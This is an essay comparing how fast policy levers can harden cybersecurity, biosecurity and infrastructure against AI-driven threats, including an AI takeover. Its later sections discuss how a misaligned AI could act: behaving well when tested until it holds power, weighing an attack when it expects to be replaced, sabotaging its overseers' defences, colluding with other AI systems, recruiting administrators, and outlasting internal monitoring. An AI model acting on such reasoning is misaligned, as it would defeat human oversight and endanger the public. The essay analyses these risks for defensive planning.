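Since the end of 2017, the US Department of Defense has required contractors that handle sensitive information to put 110 security controls in place. Contractors could certify their own compliance, and many did so wrongly. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, commissioned by a company that sells compliance services, 87% scored below 70 on the department's scale, where full compliance scores 110.

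The US Department of Defense announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check contractors' claims that they meet its cybersecurity requirements. It published the first version in January 2020, replaced it with a simpler one in 2021 and began putting the requirement into contracts on 10 November 2025. The first phase relies mostly on self-assessment. Outside certification is due to start in November 2026, and the requirement is due to cover all relevant contracts from November 2028, nine years after the announcement.

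The effect on coverage isn't known yet. The department estimated that about 77,000 companies would need an outside assessment, but assessors had issued only a few hundred certificates when the first phase began. Certifying everyone by November 2028 would take about 26,000 assessments a year. Procurement rules can therefore run into a shortage of assessors, much as Project Glasswing ran short of people to review flaws.

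Procurement could also help spread new encryption. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal systems to move to methods that should withstand future quantum computers. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* predicts that the order's purchasing changes will extend the requirement beyond the government, since suppliers would probably sell the same products to everyone. Upgrading has since become more urgent because AI companies have found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies called for faster upgrades, though they saw no immediate, widespread threat and set no timetable.

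### Card fraud and the 2015 liability shift

Liability makes someone pay for the harm that follows from weak protection. In 2011 most American payment cards stored their data on a magnetic stripe that criminals could easily copy. Cards with a chip, which produces a new code for each purchase, had been common in France since the 1990s. American shops had little reason to buy chip readers because the bank that issued a counterfeited card usually bore the loss.

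Visa announced in August 2011 that, from 1 October 2015, losses from counterfeit cards would fall on whichever side had failed to upgrade to chips, and the other big card networks followed. If a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card in a shop without a chip reader, the shop's side would pay instead of the bank. If the shop had a reader but the bank had issued a card without a chip, the bank would still pay.

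In September 2015 about 392,000 American shops accepted chip cards. By December 2018 Visa counted 3.1 million, or 68% of storefronts, which implies a starting share of about 9%. Fitting the logistic curve to those shares gives a *k* of about 1 a year, twice the rate for encrypted web pages. Visa also reported that counterfeit fraud at upgraded shops had fallen by about three quarters.

Much of the crime moved to online and other remote purchases, which chips don't protect when the buyer only types in a card number. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total card fraud rose slightly. A misaligned AI could similarly target the weakest system.

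The networks could make the shift without legislation by changing their own contracts, but they gave four years' notice so that shops could buy equipment. Some shops that bought it in time then waited months for the networks' approval and had to pay for fraud in the meantime, according to a lawsuit that merchants filed in 2016. The networks originally gave fuel stations until 2017, then extended the deadline to April 2021 because replacing pumps was slow and expensive.

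### Liability for software and AI

The networks could bill a shop soon after a fraud. With most software, a harmed customer has to sue, which can take years, and licence terms often rule out claims. In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed making companies liable when their products fell short of basic security standards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House cyber plan would hold software companies liable for attacks* (2023). The plan needed Congress to act, and experts expected resistance from businesses and Republicans.

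Three years later Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, was still arguing for a version of it. In Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026), he says liability for every software error would kill software development. He prefers a safe harbour that would protect companies that take basic steps, such as using the latest secure version of an open-source package, and hold the others responsible.

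Suppose basic protection costs a company $200,000 and cuts its chance of a breach from 10% to 4%. A breach would cost the company $1 million and its customers $5 million. The table shows the company's expected cost under three rules.

| Rule | No protection | Basic protection |
|---|---|---|
| No liability for customers' losses | $100,000 | $240,000 |
| Liability for all losses | $600,000 | $440,000 |
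| Liability with a safe harbour | $600,000 | $240,000 |

Without liability, the company does nothing. Either form of liability makes basic protection worth buying, and the safe harbour rewards it more. But suppose a further measure costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a breach from 4% to 1%. Under full liability, it reduces the company's expected losses by $180,000, so the company buys it. Under the safe harbour, it reduces them by only $30,000, so the company does not. The safe harbour's list of basic steps would therefore need regular updates, especially if AI kept making attacks cheaper.

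*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes strict liability for harm done by advanced AI, whatever precautions the company took. American courts already apply this rule to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. Under strict liability, juries would not have to decide what counts as careful AI development. But strict liability has less effect on disasters that cost more than the company is worth, and a court can't award damages after a takeover.

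A broader EU directive on defective products, which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people it injures can claim compensation without proving negligence. Australia may go further with AI. Its government has accepted the recommendations of a review that proposed considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

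### The White House proposal to relax liability

At a meeting on 12 November, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force discussed how US critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The force urged agencies to limit attacked companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg.

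The accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News presents the relief as a way to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as protection from enforcement for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. According to Geller, the task force argues that the risks have changed for organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place".

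In October the task force's leaders had emphasised the responsibility of AI developers. Its head, Jay Clayton, told developers whose products hack websites "you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A vice chair pointed to existing product-liability law in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Holding developers responsible is compatible with the relief if the relief covers only the companies that were attacked. A hospital can do little about how a new AI model behaves, while the model's developer can test and restrict it.

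Relief could also produce more reports, which would help the government recognise a takeoff. But hospitals and utilities would have less reason to improve their security during the year when they might need it most. Those 12 months are almost as long as the 13-month takeoff in the growth-law example. Limiting relief to organisations that report promptly and already had basic protection, as in Knake's safe harbour, would keep much of the incentive to improve security. A request to federal agencies doesn't bind states, many of which require companies to take reasonable measures to protect residents' personal data, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

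### Insurance

An insurer that pays for breaches has a reason to ask its customers to prevent them. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, insurers more than doubled US prices for cyber insurance by the end of 2021. Many also began refusing to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication. They could change their application forms within months, without waiting for a regulator.

Use of multi-factor login did rise. Okta, which sells login software, found that 35% of its business customers' users signed in this way in January 2020 and 64% in January 2023. However, the pandemic moved millions of people to remote work in the same period, and regulators were also pushing for multi-factor login. According to RSA Conference, FTC settlements now usually specify multi-factor login, but never mentioned it ten years earlier. In a survey for the State of Indiana's *State of Hoosier Cybersecurity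 2025 Report* (2025), organisations listed multi-factor login among their most common changes since 2021, but that doesn't show that insurers were responsible.

Evidence on whether the requirement raised security is also mixed. A 2023 Microsoft study found that multi-factor login cut the risk of account takeover by more than 99%. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan found a much smaller effect when it compared companies' security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Companies with multi-factor login were about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, and only if they used it for all remote access, administrators' accounts and critical data. One unprotected login can be enough for an attacker. In February 2024 criminals entered Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, through a remote-access portal without multi-factor login.

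Insurers often rely on what customers tell them. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a customer's policy after a ransomware attack, having found that the customer used multi-factor login on its firewall but not on its servers. Checking every answer in advance would cost more, though insurers have done it in other fields.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began in 1866, a year after an exploding boiler on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people. It spent much of its premium income on sending engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, but owners who didn't want inspections could go without insurance. Around 1910 the United States still had more than 1,300 boiler explosions a year, partly because there were many more boilers. Massachusetts passed a boiler safety law in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people. Engineers published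 a national code by 1915, almost half a century after the company began.

Cyber insurers have less reason to prevent the largest disasters because they may not have to pay for them. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function, which could include an attack that causes a national blackout.

### Defaults set by a few companies

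Most websites used to send pages unencrypted because their owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. In 2013 staff from Mozilla, a university and a digital rights group set up a non-profit to give certificates away. Its service, Let's Encrypt, opened to the public in December 2015 and let web servers request and renew certificates automatically. Hosting companies could then make encryption the default for thousands of customers at once.

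Browser makers put pressure on websites to encrypt their pages. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages that asked for passwords as "not secure". In July 2018, five months after Google announced the change, Chrome extended the label to all other unencrypted pages. Customers of shops that had ignored advice about encryption now saw a warning. The share of encrypted pages doubled in the four years after Let's Encrypt opened.

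Defaults can spread much faster when one company controls both the software and the accounts. In 2021 Google turned on two-step login for more than 150 million users and later reported that break-ins to those accounts had halved. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, saw quantum-resistant encryption in about 2% of connections in early 2024. Chrome then made it the default, probably without most users noticing, and by October 2025 more than half of the human traffic Cloudflare handled used it. On the logistic curve, that is a *k* of about 2.4 a year.

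Eight large technology firms, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption in December, according to Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). These firms can update their own browsers, phones and cloud services, but they don't control the factory equipment and older bank systems that also use encryption.

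### Objections

Companies can meet a requirement without becoming secure. In September 2013 an assessor certified that the retailer Target met the card industry's security standard, and two months later criminals began stealing the details of 40 million cards from its checkouts. Criminals can also encrypt their pages, and by the end of 2020 more than 80% of fake login pages used encryption. Tests that imitate an attacker, like those NIST plans for DNA suppliers, are harder to pass without being secure.

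Requirements burden small companies most. The defence department estimated that outside certification under CMMC would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000, not counting the security controls themselves. At that price, a company with ten staff might stop selling to the department. Subsidies or systems shared by many small companies would reduce this burden. Exempting small companies would be even cheaper but would leave gaps, as it would in DNA screening.

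Rules also go out of date. CMMC uses a version of NIST's controls that NIST replaced in May 2024, a year and a half before CMMC first appeared in contracts. In 2017 NIST stopped advising regular password changes because they led people to choose predictable passwords, but many companies and auditors went on requiring them. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who spoke alongside Knake, expects the same problem with AI, because an outsider can now trick a company's own software into doing harm. A rule that requires a result, such as fixing known flaws within a fixed time, goes out of date more slowly than one that lists methods. For example, CISA can add to its list of flaws every week without changing the directive.

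Regulators can also end up serving the companies they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. The FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. AI regulators could face the same pressure, since most of the people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that build them. Under the White House accord, AI companies choose their own auditors. Large companies may also support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Publishing test results and having a public body choose the auditors would help, though neither would end the shortage of independent experts.

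### The fastest levers

| Lever | Time to create | Coverage once it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Order under existing powers | Days to months | Deadlines of two weeks to six months under CISA's directive |
| Mandate that needs a new law | More than five years for the Cyber Resilience Act | New products only |
| Procurement | More than six years for CMMC | Three more years planned |
| Liability | Four years' notice for chip cards | 9% to 68% of shops in just over three years |
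| Insurance | About a year | Uncertain, and only for buyers of insurance |
| Default | Five months' notice for Chrome's warning, over two years to set up free certificates | From months to several years |

Defaults set by a company that controls the software give the widest coverage fastest once they exist, because users don't have to do anything. Orders under existing powers are the quickest to create. Insurers can move almost as fast, but their requirements reach only companies that want insurance, and compliance is hard to verify. New laws and procurement rules take the longest, although governments can draft them in advance.

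The choice of lever matters less where protection requires new equipment. Visa could have set an earlier date than 2015, but shops would still have needed millions of chip readers. Defaults also can't help where no company controls the systems, as with DNA synthesis. Combining levers can work well, because a default can cover most users within months and a mandate can then cover the remaining systems that don't update automatically.

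Policies adopted early also need to be maintained. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to recommend national cyber defences, published its proposals in March 2020. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), by the commission's successor, CSC 2.0, found that the share of proposals fully in place fell from 48% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. It also reports that lapsed contracts and weaker liability protections had strained cooperation between government and industry.

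## Which measures fit into weeks, months or years, and whether that is enough

A company that runs its customers' accounts can require safer logins for millions of them within months, while a utility that orders a large transformer waits years for delivery. Five features explain most of the difference.

Each party involved in a measure can delay it. Google decided on its own to turn on two-step login, but screening most of the world's DNA orders depends on about 200 suppliers and several governments. Measures that require physical production also have to wait for factory capacity, which takes time to expand even with more money. A new law can add years, unless an agency already has the power it needs, as CISA did when it set patching deadlines. Without a finished design, the lag includes research of unknown length, as in the search for an AIDS vaccine. How long the protection lasts depends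 on upkeep. A patch fixes one flaw, and new flaws soon need more patches, while some respirators keep for more than ten years in a warehouse.

One bad feature is enough to make a measure slow, as some of the defences against airborne disease show.

### Respirators and clean air

Respirators, air filters and germicidal lamps work against almost any virus that spreads through the air. People can therefore put them in place before anyone knows which virus to expect, which is impossible with most vaccines.

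In 2022 the US stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95 respirators, which are tight-fitting masks that filter the air the wearer breathes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, they would last the country's roughly 50 million essential workers barely ten days. In *Increasing Respiratory Protection for the Next Pandemic*, the Center for Health Security expects early demand in a pandemic to exceed both the stockpile and any extra output factories could manage.

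Reusable masks would make the problem much smaller. The biosecurity team at the funder Open Philanthropy favours elastomeric respirators, which are rubbery masks with replaceable filters, in its plan *The Four Pillars*. Each typically removes at least 99% of incoming particles, costs less than $50 and works for six months without a new filter. The team estimates that protecting 12 to 45 million American workers would probably be enough to prevent infrastructure from collapsing. At $50 each, masks for 45 million workers would cost $2.25 billion. If 50 million workers each used one N95 a day instead, they would need 9 billion in six months, about 17 times the 2022 stock.

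Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the team, told 80,000 Hours that some defences of this kind could be surprisingly affordable, at least as a way to gain time for more expensive ones. But the masks have to be made before the emergency. In 2020 manufacturers took many months to raise their output of N95s, even though customers were ready to buy every one.

Cleaner air protects people who aren't wearing masks. Engineers measure ventilation and filtration in air changes an hour. If infected people release virus at a steady rate, its concentration is roughly inversely proportional to the number of air changes, so going from three to eight an hour would cut it to about three eighths of its previous level. A portable filter works as soon as it is plugged in, but rebuilding a ventilation system takes much longer. In March 2021 Congress approved $122 billion that schools could spend on ventilation,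 among many other things, and gave them until September 2024 to commit the money.

Far-UVC is a band of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs and, on the evidence so far, is safe for people in the room. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which far-UVC cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4%. Ventilation would have needed 184 more air changes an hour to do the same, and the CDC recommends at least five for workplaces. The reduction could be much smaller in real buildings. The article's author works for Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that promotes the technology.

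The lamps are already on sale, and no American regulator has to approve their installation, but that also means no regulator vouches for them. Schools and offices want evidence from trials in real buildings, but those trials are a public good, so no manufacturer has much reason to pay for them.

Price is another obstacle. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped* cites an assessment that current lamps are still too expensive to install everywhere, although it also cites an unpublished estimate that one extra air change costs about $14 with germicidal ultraviolet light and $136 with ventilation. Cheaper solid-state lamps may be five to ten years away.

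Vitalik Buterin roughly estimates that better air might cut transmission fourfold, telling infected people at once to isolate might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to immunity might cut it 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, enough to stop even measles, in which one case infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune.

The estimate depends on full coverage. If better air reaches only half of the places where people infect one another, transmission falls by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6, instead of 4. With half coverage for each of the three defences, the combined reduction is a factor of about 2.9 instead of 18. That would almost be enough to stop a virus like the original COVID-19 strain, where each case infected about three other people, but measles would still spread quickly.

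### Twelve measures in order of speed

The table gives the time from the decision to start a measure until it covers enough of its targets. Some ranges come from a single case, and the ranges for respirators and far-UVC are rough estimates.

| Measure | Who must act | Lag | Evidence | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a public AI model | One government and one company | Hours to days | The order on Claude Fable 5 | Deciding that there is an emergency |
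| Forced software updates, where an update system exists | Software makers and some owners | 2 weeks to 3 months | Two weeks on average to write a patch, a median of 43 days to install it | Testing by owners |
| Account lockdown, such as compulsory two-step login | Companies that run the accounts | Weeks to 12 months | Google's change in 2021, insurers' requirements | Old systems outside the central login |
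| Verified screening by the largest DNA suppliers | NIST and the suppliers | 11 to 18 months | The 340-day schedule of NSTM-6, with some room for delay | Testing software and suppliers |
| Vaccinating half a rich country against a new virus | Companies, regulators, clinics and the public | About 19 months | COVID-19 in the United States | Manufacture and injections |
| Reusable respirators for essential workers | Governments and manufacturers | 6 to 24 months | Mask production in 2020 | Factory output |
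| Emergency operating plans for the grid | Regulators and grid operators | 1 to 2 years | The first US standard for solar storms | Agreeing on the rule |
| Spare large transformers | Utilities and a few manufacturers | 2 to 4 years | Delivery times since 2024 | Factory queue |
| Better ventilation and filters in buildings | Building owners | 1 to 4 years | The school funding of 2021 | Money and building work |
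| Screening by 80% of DNA suppliers | Several governments and about 200 suppliers | 3.5 to 4.5 years | IFP's target of 2030 | New laws |
| Far-UVC in most public buildings | Researchers, manufacturers and building owners | 3 to 10 years | Missing trials and expensive lamps | Evidence from real buildings |
| Moving old C and C++ code to safe languages | Everyone who maintains it | Months for one program, ten years or more for most code | The translation of Bun, a Google engineer's dates of 2035 to 2060 | Testing, certification and devices that nobody updates |

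The measures that take less than a year don't require a factory or a new law. The fastest, suspending a public model, does little against an AI takeover that begins inside the company.

The next table compares these lags with the takeoff window, assuming clear evidence of takeoff arrives two years from now. Work that waits for this evidence has only the window, and work that starts now has two more years. A measure counts as ready if the long end of its range fits into the time available.

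| Window | Work starts | Time available | Ready, in addition to the measures in the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | When the window opens | 3 months | Model suspension, forced updates |
| 1 year | When the window opens | 12 months | Account lockdown |
| 3 months | Now | 27 months | Screening by the largest DNA suppliers, respirators, grid plans |
| 1 year | Now | 36 months | Nothing more in full, but some transformers and ventilation |
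| 5 years | When the window opens | 60 months | Transformers, ventilation, 80% DNA screening, vaccination |
| 5 years | Now | 84 months | Nothing more in full, but some far-UVC and much safer code |

A three-month window with a two-year head start leaves more time than a one-year window with no head start. The measures that can wait for clear evidence are mainly those that consist of software or orders. Vaccination appears only in the five-year rows because work on the vaccine itself can't start until the virus is known.

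The result depends on when the evidence is assumed to arrive. If it arrived in six months and the window lasted three, work that started now would have only nine months. Of the twelve measures, only model suspension and forced updates would be sure to finish in that time.

### How much AI labour shortens a lag

Defenders could use AI to work faster, but only on part of the job. Let *f* be the share of a lag *L* that AI can speed up, and let *a* be how many times faster that part becomes. The new lag is

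*L* · (1 − *f* + *f*/*a*).

If half of a 24-month measure is compressible, speeding up that half tenfold shortens the total to 24 × (0.5 + 0.05), or about 13 months. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 12 months that can't be compressed. In computing, this limit is called Amdahl's law. The table shows the same calculation for other 24-month measures.

| Share AI can speed up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
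|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21 months | 19 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 13 months | 5 months | 3 months |

Once AI is ten times as fast, widening the range of work it can do matters more than making it even faster. AI would have to speed up 97% of the work tenfold to fit a 24-month measure into a three-month window.

AI can greatly speed up the adoption of only a few of these measures. If a transformer takes 36 months and AI can speed up only the six months of design and paperwork, doing that part ten times faster cuts the total to about 31 months. For DNA screening, IFP reports that AI can gather some of the information about a customer for about $0.20, but that doesn't shorten the wait for a law. IFP expects new medical countermeasures to take years even with AI-accelerated research, because approvals and public attitudes can delay their use.

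The formula assumes that the stages follow one another and that *f* stays fixed. Governments can overlap stages, as the US did in Operation Warp Speed, and a regulator that trusts an AI's analysis might need less time to review it. Robots could eventually speed up factories and building work too. That would raise *f* for physical measures, but probably late in a takeoff, when little time remained.

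### The argument that hardening comes too late

The pessimistic argument makes four claims:

- The takeoff window will be short.
- Most adoption lags are longer than the window.
- AI can't shorten the lags enough.
- Society won't start early.

If all four claims are true, most hardening will arrive too late. An optimist has to show that at least one is wrong by a wide enough margin to change that. For example, cutting a lag from 24 months to 13 doesn't help if the window lasts three months.

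The AI Futures Project defends the claim that the window is short, mainly because a self-improvement loop needs rapid adoption only inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *AI as Normal Technology* that a system would get access to important decisions only after performing reliably in less important ones. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Tom Davidson, who has estimated takeoff speeds for Forethought, argues in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that an AI takeover would need large amounts of physical infrastructure, which takes years to build. Defenders whose AI was six months behind might therefore still have time.

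The paperclip example applies to a clumsy system but not to one that recognises a test and behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to help people detect it. Davidson's point is stronger, but the extra years help only if people realise what the AI is doing.

The time available is easier to estimate when the attackers are people. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between learning that leading models will have a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment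 Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between leading and publicly available models at a few months at most.

These estimates are compatible if the few months apply to attackers who can rent computing power and the couple of years to those with only a laptop. The deadline would then depend on the better-equipped attackers, and a buffer of a few months leaves time only for updates and some tightening of account security. Toner would lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of dangerous abilities and forecasting them earlier. She excludes AI takeover from her argument, writing that people have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals misuse but none with machines more capable than themselves.

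### Whether partial protection is enough

If work starts when a three-month window opens, ten of the twelve measures would not be finished before it closes. Critics of the claim that most lags are too long reply that a defence can be useful before it is complete.

IFP argues for this approach in biology, with governments controlling synthetic DNA now to delay attackers until vaccines and other slower defences are ready. Controls at a chokepoint like this suit a short window because relatively few companies have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that relying on a single chokepoint makes a policy brittle, since one way round it defeats the whole policy. They are criticising restrictions on access to AI models, and they support DNA screening as one of several defences. IFP also wants controls on live pathogens and on laboratories that do experiments for hire, which would make its plan less dependent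 on one chokepoint.

Buterin argues that even a partial defence could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because a failed attack would put that position at risk. Suppose, for example, that the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of reaching its goals by waiting, and that it would lose everything if an attack failed. It would attack if it expected a 95% chance of success, but not if better defences cut its chance of success to 80%.

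Now suppose the AI expects its developers to replace it soon and sees only a 10% chance of reaching its goals by waiting. To deter it, defences would have to push the chance of a successful attack below 10%. Deterrence therefore works better against an AI that expects to do well by waiting than against one that doesn't, and people may not know which kind they face.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, concedes in the LessWrong discussion that a real conflict would probably be messier than the swift biological attack in his scenario. He still expects humans to lose, because by that stage the AI would be more capable and in a better position.

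### Whether defenders will have AI they can trust

Buterin's main reply to *AI 2027* is that defenders would have powerful AI too. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. AI would then speed up physical work as well, and *f* in the compression formula could approach 1.

Past experience with software security gives some reason to think defenders can keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that automatic tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the tools a normal part of development. The early internet was much less secure, and at one point 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Defenders eventually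 caught up because attackers did not control the tools that defenders used.

A delay of a few months might matter in a takeover. Kokotajlo expects power to become concentrated and, unlike Davidson, thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. He also expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back more than three months. A careful company could therefore fall behind the leaders just when its AI was most needed for defence. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, adds that several misaligned systems might cooperate against people instead of checking one another.

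Davidson suggests a test for sabotage in which a company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defences, asks human experts for their own 50, and treats any excellent idea the AI missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubts that the result would persuade anyone, because experts disagree about which ideas are best. An AI could fund many impressive projects but neglect the ones that would stop it, and its overseers might not agree that anything was wrong.

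The test would work better on tasks with checkable answers. People can measure whether a filter removes particles or a patch closes a known flaw, whoever designed it, but they can't easily check whether a list of defences leaves out the most important one. Defenders should therefore get as much help as possible from today's systems, whose limits they know better, which is another reason to start early.

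Keeping several companies near the front would give defenders more choice. Buterin therefore thinks opposing openly released models has become riskier, and Kokotajlo agrees. Narayanan and Kapoor also support open models but acknowledge that releasing them could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Defenders can run an open model themselves, but so can attackers, and nobody can recall it after release.

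### Whether anyone will start early

The record on defensive measures so far is poor. In the LessWrong discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by other AI systems. According to IFP, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on securing DNA synthesis, and nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame the difficulty of hardening on ordinary problems of government. Hardening requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the United States has become bad at. The president alone can issue an order to a few AI companies, and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Such orders are therefore tempting even when hardening would protect people better.

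But the claim that society won't start early is a prediction about what people will choose, and some work has begun, including the new DNA screening policy and Project Glasswing. Much of the rest would be cheap. IFP wants to increase the number of people working on DNA security fivefold, to only about 250. Masks for 45 million workers would cost less than the $3.35 billion that Congress approved for Y2K repairs in 1998.

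Many measures are also useful if there is no takeover. Patched software keeps out criminals, and cleaner air reduces ordinary illness. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend steps that they expect to be useful whatever happens with AI, including early warning systems and help for defenders who want to adopt AI.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) adds a competitive reason. Countries that limit the damage from AI accidents could overtake rivals that developed advanced AI first. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $40 billion a year to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only $10 billion a year. The second country's cumulative net gain catches up six years after the first country starts. Officials could use this argument with colleagues who doubt that a takeover is possible.

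However, self-interest gives countries more reason to adopt some of these measures than others. They notice the benefits of reliable software and fewer accidents every year. They have much less incentive to stockpile masks or run trials of far-UVC lamps, because the benefits may not appear for decades.

For those measures, the AI Futures Project offers a different argument, drawn from the first months of COVID-19. Some commentators saw infections growing exponentially in Wuhan and predicted a pandemic. Others thought the danger was too speculative to act on, because such predictions rarely come true. The AI Futures Project argues that officials should have acted on their best guess, because certainty would have come too late. Critics could reply that many scares have come to nothing. The Project answers that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none. This argument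 is persuasive for cheap measures that remain useful for years, but less so for expensive ones that wear out.

### Defences against a far more capable system

Even defences that are ready on time might not stop a system far more capable than people. To explain why, the AI Futures Project contrasts ordinary computer security with protection against a foreign intelligence service. Ordinary security relies on the assumptions that people know some of their friends and enemies for certain, that attackers will spend less than a state would, and that no hacker can escape or change the legal system. A superintelligent opponent could break all three, for example by recruiting an administrator, which two-step login does little to prevent.

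Buterin's argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences by hacking them, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold.

He expects defence against hacking to win in the end, because developers will be able to run the best flaw-finding agents on their code before they release it. His evidence is a falling trend in flaws per thousand lines of code, which is weak because it comes from a survey that an AI tool compiled. He accepts that an attacker who alone had a superintelligent flaw-finder would do well at first. To protect public debate, he wants people to have their own AI systems, loyal to them, beginning with politicians, officials and programmers in key companies. Kokotajlo replies that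 in his scenario nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late.

Buterin also excludes some threats from his biological argument, including mosquito-sized drones and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, objects more generally that a superintelligent system would probably find a better method than any people had thought to defend against. Hardening protects only against methods that someone has identified, so no list of measures can answer this objection.

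Hardening is more likely to work earlier, against systems near human ability that still depend on ordinary computers, suppliers and people. Patched servers and DNA screening would force such a system to take more risks, which could expose it while people can still shut it down. The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for monitoring and restricting AI systems inside companies. It expects these controls to fail eventually, but in the version of its scenario that humanity survives, mediocre controls hold long enough for researchers to find something better.
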